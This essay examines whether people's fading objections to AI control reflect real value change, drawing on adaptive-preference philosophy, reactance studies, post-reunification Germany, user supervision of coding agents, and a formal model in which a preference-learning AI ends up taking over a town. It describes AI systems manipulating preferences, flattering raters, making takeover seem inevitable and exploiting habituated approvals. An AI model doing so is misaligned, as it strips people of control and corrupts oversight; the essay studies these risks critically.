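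The economist Amartya Sen argued that satisfaction can be a misleading measure of welfare, because someone who has lived in poverty all her life may learn to want no more than she can expect to get. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, in India, who had no reliable clean water. They didn't think of their conditions as unhealthy until a government programme taught them to. A system that learned their preferences before the programme would have put little weight on clean water. Similarly, if people came to expect little say over their institutions, a system that learned their preferences might put little weight on human control.

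Other philosophers warn against dismissing preferences just because they have adapted to circumstances. Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), argues that deprived people are often making reasonable bargains with bad options. A woman may put up with a domineering husband because she needs the home, even if she dislikes the arrangement as much as any outsider does. Khader objects to an adapted preference only if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing and that person would probably give it up in better conditions. Donald Bruckner, in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009), argues that people can have good reason to act on such preferences if they would endorse them on reflection. Nearly everyone has some adapted preferences, and they need not involve self-deception. For example, an athlete who realises that she will never reach the Olympics may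 come to love coaching.

### How an objection can fade

Suppose a resident once objected to an AI running her town and no longer does. At least four processes could explain the change:

1. Habituation. She has lived with the arrangement for so long that she no longer reacts to it.
2. Rationalisation. She can't change the arrangement, so she has found reasons to think well of it.
3. Learning. She has discovered that the AI governs well, or that she doesn't miss having a say.
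4. Influence. The AI has worked on her opinion, perhaps by choosing what news she sees.

Of the reasons a person might come to accept losing control, learning has the best claim to count, although it may not change her values. If an AI makes good decisions, that can answer an instrumental objection to losing control, but not an intrinsic one. Her values change only if she finds, after living without control, that she cares less about it than she thought.

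Habituation changes what a person notices rather than what she values. A man who no longer hears the motorway outside his bedroom may still vote to move it. Rationalisation shouldn't count as a change in values either, since it would probably disappear if she could change the arrangement. Influence by the AI is harder to classify. If the AI gave her true and relevant reasons, she has learned something, but if it flattered her or hid the alternatives, her new opinion is mostly evidence of the AI's skill at persuasion.

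A reasonable test is whether a person would keep her new opinion if she knew how she had formed it and could go back to the old arrangement. Khader and Bruckner could both accept something like this. But a permanent loss of control makes the test impossible.

### Restrictions that people can't escape

Psychologists have long had evidence both that people resist restrictions on their freedom and that they talk themselves into accepting them. *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) proposed that the response depends on whether the restriction seems certain.

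In their first experiment, 76 undergraduates read that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. One group read nothing else. Another read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third read that it would take effect if most officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with the group that read nothing else, students who thought the law was certain liked lower limits more, and those who thought it was only likely liked them less (though this second difference fell just short of statistical significance). Both effects came from frequent drivers and were absent among students who rarely drove, and so had little to lose.

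Perhaps the students took the law's certainty as a sign that it was a good one. To test this, the researchers asked 258 Americans about a ban on using a phone while driving, and told half of them that the ban was planned for India. When the ban was described as certain, people who thought it would apply to them rated using a phone while driving as less important to them than the India group did. When it was described as uncertain, they rated it as more important. Both groups got the same information about how certain the ban was, so that information alone can't explain the result.

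If people reacted to AI rule in this way, they would object most while they could still prevent it and much less once it was permanent. A learner that measured only current objections would find them weakest in the towns that had lost control most completely. An AI could also weaken people's objections in advance by convincing them that its rule was inevitable.

These experiments were small, with about 25 students per group in the first, and they recorded what people thought just after reading about a law. Laurin and colleagues also suspect that some restrictions are too sudden or abhorrent for anyone to rationalise, such as a decree that the state will arrange all marriages. Permanent AI rule might be another. They add that citizens may rationalise a regime that seems permanent, then turn on it when they learn that similar regimes have fallen. In that case their aversion would have survived,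 but nobody could have detected it while the regime looked secure.

Evidence about real laws is similar. *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation* (Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm, 2025) reports seven studies and finds that people resisted rules less once they were in force. According to the Technical University of Munich (2025), the studies included representative surveys on workplace smoking bans in several European countries, seatbelt laws in the United States and stricter speed limits in the Netherlands, as well as experiments on measures such as a vaccine mandate and a meat tax. Some of the drop in resistance may come from learning, since a smoker who dreaded the ban may find that stepping outside is not very hard. Voters also remained able to repeal these laws.

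### What people come to want from a government

Germany's division after 1945 gave economists a rare chance to study how decades under a regime affect people's preferences. In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs Schuendeln (2005) compared East and West Germans after reunification in 1990. East Germans were more in favour of redistribution and state intervention, even after the researchers allowed for their economic interests. The difference was especially large among older people, who had lived under communism for longer. The researchers calculated that the difference would take one to two generations to disappear.

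Adaptation may take longer than that. *Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (2023) finds that East Germans still had stronger preferences for redistribution than West Germans 27 years after reunification, and that the two groups were converging more and more slowly. Evidence from people born after reunification suggests that parents passed on their preferences. If people adapted to AI rule in the same way, their children might inherit a low weight on control without ever having had control themselves.

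NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences* reports two explanations that the original researchers suggested. The regime may have indoctrinated people, or they may have gotten used to an intrusive state. A learner with only the survey answers couldn't tell whether deliberate influence or habituation had shaped them.

People can also want a generous state without wanting to obey one. Forty years of one-party rule had changed what East Germans wanted a government to do, but they still wanted to choose their government, and in 1989 they filled the streets and helped to bring down the one they had.

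Support for self-government seems to depend partly on practising it. *On the endogeneity of political preferences* (Fuchs-Schündeln and Schündeln, 2015) compared people in the same country and year who had lived under democracy for different lengths of time, using 380,000 observations from 104 countries between 1994 and 2013. In a country that has been democratic for 40 years, for example, a 30-year-old has had 30 years of democracy and a 60-year-old has had 40. People with more experience of democracy supported it more. About 8.5 extra years had as much effect on support as having a secondary rather than a primary education.

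Goethe University Frankfurt's *Love for democracy takes time* notes that people get used to dictatorships as well. People's approval of the system they live under is therefore weak evidence that it is better than the alternative. Support for an AI's rule might rise over 20 years, but support for self-government might also have risen if the same people had governed themselves during that time.

### Resistance that lasts

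Psychologists call the urge to resist "reactance." *A 50-Year Review of Psychological Reactance Theory* (Rosenberg and Siegel, 2018) describes it as a motivational state that arises when something threatens or removes a person's freedom and drives her to restore it. In a classic experiment that Laurin and colleagues cite, participants rated a record as much more desirable after learning they couldn't choose it as a gift.

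Given half a century of research on reactance, people are unlikely to accept every loss of control quietly. But as Laurin and colleagues point out, little if any of that research concerns restrictions that people couldn't get round. Participants who wanted the record, for example, could still buy it. An AI might also avoid provoking reactance. *Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026) discusses how to use the theory when designing persuasive messages, and an AI seeking more power could use the same advice.

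Losing control may keep harming people after they stop protesting. In 1976 the psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin reported an experiment in a Connecticut nursing home. They encouraged residents on one floor to make their own decisions, let them choose when to see a film and gave each a plant to look after. On another floor, they stressed that the staff would take care of everything. The residents with more to decide became happier, more alert and more active than the others. Each group was a single floor, so some other difference between the floors could explain part of the result.

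Nursing home residents are about as used to having others decide for them as anyone. If being given a few choices benefited them, they hadn't adapted as fully as their lack of complaint might suggest. A learner that recorded only what residents asked for would have missed this, though one that also tracked their health might have detected it. The result concerns the effects of having control, so it supports an instrumental reason to protect that control. It doesn't show that the residents valued control for its own sake.

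### How people supervise AI as they get used to it

Nobody has lived under AI rule, but many people have spent months supervising AI agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how users of Claude Code, a tool that writes and runs code, change their habits with experience. At the time of the study, the tool asked for permission before each action unless the user told it not to. People who had used it fewer than 50 times let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by their 750th session, users did so in more than 40%.

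Experienced users also interrupted the tool more often. New users stopped it in 5% of turns (a turn is the work that follows one message from the user), and experienced users in around 9%. Anthropic concludes that people were moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, however, says that experienced users don't intervene much more often than new ones.

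The rise in interruptions is small compared with the number of approvals it replaces. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that each message sets off about ten actions on average. A user who approves every action makes about ten decisions a turn, while one who lets them all run without approval and interrupts in 9% of turns steps in about once every 110 actions. The second user may still be supervising well if she interrupts at the right moments, but the records don't show whether she does.

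The interruptions also don't show much concern about authority. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% happened because the tool was slow, stuck or doing too much, and only 7% because users wanted to take the next step themselves. Experienced users may also have interrupted more because they set harder tasks. People who disliked the tool probably gave it up long before their 750th session, so some of the apparent change may reflect which users remained.

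Programmers who check an AI's finished work show a more worrying pattern. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents had proposed for public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22% between reviewers' first tenth of reviews and their last.

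Yu and colleagues think habituation fits these results better than earned trust, because a reviewer who trusted the agents more would approve more of their code but still inspect it just as closely. Comments fell most among reviewers who became much more approving. But fewer comments may not mean less inspection. Reviewers mostly comment on what needs fixing, so better code would produce more approvals and fewer comments even if they read every line. The proposed changes stayed about the same size, and approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The agents' code may still have improved, since all four main agents received updates that year. The researchers had no direct measure of its quality and accept that the reviewers may have been right to relax.

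How people answer requests for permission provides better evidence of habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) defends the company's decision to replace most of these requests with automatic checks. It reports that paid testers blocked about 17% of planted dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. A good record is a reason to expect the next command to be safe, but not a reason to approve a plainly dangerous command after reading it. However, the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little reason to be careful. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found a similar decline among software practitioners, who described clicking through familiar requests and skipping checks when short of time. It concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. *From Delegation to Action Approval*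 (2026) cites older research in which people paid less attention to warnings the more often they saw them.

Trust, habit and fading concern should affect supervision differently. If users trust an agent because of its record, they should relax their supervision faster with a reliable agent than with an unreliable one, and tighten it after a serious mistake. If habit explains the decline in supervision, it should happen with both agents, and attention should recover after a break or when the request looks different. If users no longer care who decides, they shouldn't change their settings when told that they have just approved something against their wishes.

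So far, there is little evidence that concern about losing control fades. Claude Code users approved 97% of requests to carry out single actions but rejected 39% of the plans it proposed. In the study of agentic coding, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only 20% of those about how to do it. Americans have kept telling pollsters that humans must control AI even as they use it more. Sharma and colleagues found that potential for disempowerment grew over the period they studied, but a rise in risky conversations doesn't show that users had stopped caring about control.

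A learner could still mistake the decline in supervision for a decline in people's wish for control. Users' later behavior would be even easier to misread, because automatic approval has been the default for most individual and small-team users of Claude Code since August 2026. Many of those who now never check an action will just have kept the default setting.

### A weight that falls by a fifth each year

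The formula U = B − w·L shows how much a gradual decline could matter. Take the earlier case with B = 10, L = 1 and w = 25, and let the action be a permanent takeover of a town. As residents grow used to AI in other parts of their lives, w falls by 20% a year:

w(t) = 25 × 0.8^t

where t is the number of years. The takeover scores −15 today. After four years w is 10.2, so the takeover still scores −0.2. After five years w is 8.2, the penalty no longer outweighs the benefit, and a learner that uses people's current preferences takes control.

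If the aversion started ten times as strong, with w at 250, w would fall below 10 after 15 years, only ten years later than it otherwise would. Lexical priority wouldn't help if people stopped believing in it.

The learner in this example is right about what people want at any moment, but it has no rule for which of their wishes count when they want different things at different times. This is closely related to Russell's open problem of how to ensure that an AI has no incentive to change people's preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, including Russell, 2024) presents a formal model of both problems.

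In the usual model of an AI's decisions, one fixed reward function scores everything it does. Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ (theta) for the person's state of mind, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change θ as well as the world. The AI chooses its actions to maximise a total such as

Σ R_θ(s, a, s′)

Here s is the state of the world, a is the AI's action, s′ is the next state, and the sum runs over time. The designer has to decide which θ to use for scoring at each step.

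To see how much this matters, suppose w stays at 25 unless the AI takes control, and falls by 20% a year once it does. Suppose also that the benefit is 10 a year. The table shows three ways of scoring a takeover against leaving people in charge.

| Whose preferences score each year | Total over 5 years | Total over 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| Residents as they were at the start | −75 | −180 |
| Residents as they are that year | −34 | +4 |
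| Residents as they are at the end | +9 | +99 |

An AI that added up each year's ratings would leave people in charge if it planned five years ahead, but take control at once if it planned 12 years ahead. Over 12 years, people's later contentment would outweigh their objections in the first five. Carroll and colleagues prove a similar general result for a simple class of problems in which a person can change only once, irreversibly. If she would give higher ratings on average after the change than she ever could before it, an AI that maximises the ratings she gives at the time will change her, provided it plans far enough ahead. In their example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates this −100 at first, but it changes him so that he rates it +100 every time afterwards, and the AI comes out ahead by the third step.

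Scoring everything by people's final preferences is worse, because their earlier objections don't count. Carroll and colleagues think chatbots are usually trained in a similar way, since raters judge a reply after it has influenced them. A chatbot can then get higher ratings by flattering the raters or hiding information from them.

If the AI planned only a short way ahead, it would have no reason to accept five bad years in return for later approval. But some influence brings an immediate reward. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets an instant response and reduces trust in the system only later, so a short-sighted system would choose it every time. In the earlier example, where w fell for other reasons, a system that looked only one year ahead would still take control in the fifth year.

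### Whose preferences should decide

Designers could fix the original preferences, so that the takeover scores −15 every year however people's feelings change. This protects residents from an AI that would wear down their objection, but it also disregards any change of mind they have for good reasons. In 1959 about two thirds of Swiss voters, all of them men, rejected giving women the vote in national elections, and in 1971 about two thirds accepted it. An AI that had fixed Swiss preferences in 1959 would have kept acting on a view that most voters later gave up. Some of today's views about control, including who deserves a say, may look as bad in 50 years.

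Fixed preferences can also hurt the person who held them. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Derek Parfit in which a man named Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, however miserable he became. The outcome also depends on when the preferences are fixed. An AI that first met Bob after he had become a conspiracy theorist would work to keep him one. Many people had grown used to AI before anyone thought to record how much they minded losing control, so the preferences that designers fixed might already be partly adapted.

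A more flexible version would use the preferences people would have had without the AI. If w would have fallen to 15 through ordinary debate but the AI's influence pushed it down to 8, the learner would use 15. This allows some moral progress, but none that depends on AI helping people think better. Someone would also have to estimate what people would have wanted without AI, which becomes harder as fewer people live in conditions like that.

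Another approach is to honour people's preferences about how they change. Someone might welcome a change of mind that came from argument or experience but reject one that came from repetition, flattery or a lack of alternatives. The learner could then score the change itself, deducting points if it lowered w in ways residents had said they didn't want. Carroll and colleagues' model can't represent such preferences directly, but they suggest extending it so that a reward function can score the move from one state of mind to another.

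This approach fits the distinction between learning and rationalisation better than fixing people's preferences does. Its weakness is that preferences about change can change too. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant has to decide whether the earlier or the later Alice has the authority to say how she may change. Most people have also never considered how they would like their attitude to AI to develop, so a system learning their preferences would often have to guess.

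The AI could instead ask for consent before doing anything likely to change people's attitude to control. Residents would then decide while they still have their original values, and they could still choose moral progress. But people may not know what they are agreeing to, just as Derek doesn't know until he is a poet. A weight that falls by a fifth each year also never reaches a point where the AI would obviously have to ask. If the AI asked at every small step, residents might end up approving its requests as automatically as programmers do. People not yet born would also have no say, as with a vote for permanent AI rule.

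Carroll and colleagues consider a stricter rule, under which an AI may follow a plan only if the person, in every state of mind she could reach, would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. The takeover fails this rule because residents with a weight of 25 reject it, however happy they would be later. The rule would protect Bob and the town, but so many plans fail it that the AI may sometimes do nothing at all. It could even block a change that most people would call progress, because their earlier selves would have opposed it.

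Every approach has a serious drawback, so it makes sense to use the strictest rules only where a mistake would be permanent. For decisions people can take back, a learner could follow their current preferences and let them find out whether they like the result. Before a permanent handover, it would need to determine why w had fallen. To do this, it could give back the decisions the town had already delegated, wait a few years and measure w again. If w rose from 8 to nearly 25, the residents had probably been habituated or resigned, like the fox without his ladder. If w stayed near 8, the case that their values had changed would be much stronger.

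Such a trial would be expensive and biased. People seem to value democracy more the longer they live under it, so residents who got their control back might come to value it partly because it's familiar. A designer could reasonably accept that bias, because a town that keeps control too long can still hand it over later, but can't take it back after giving it up for good.
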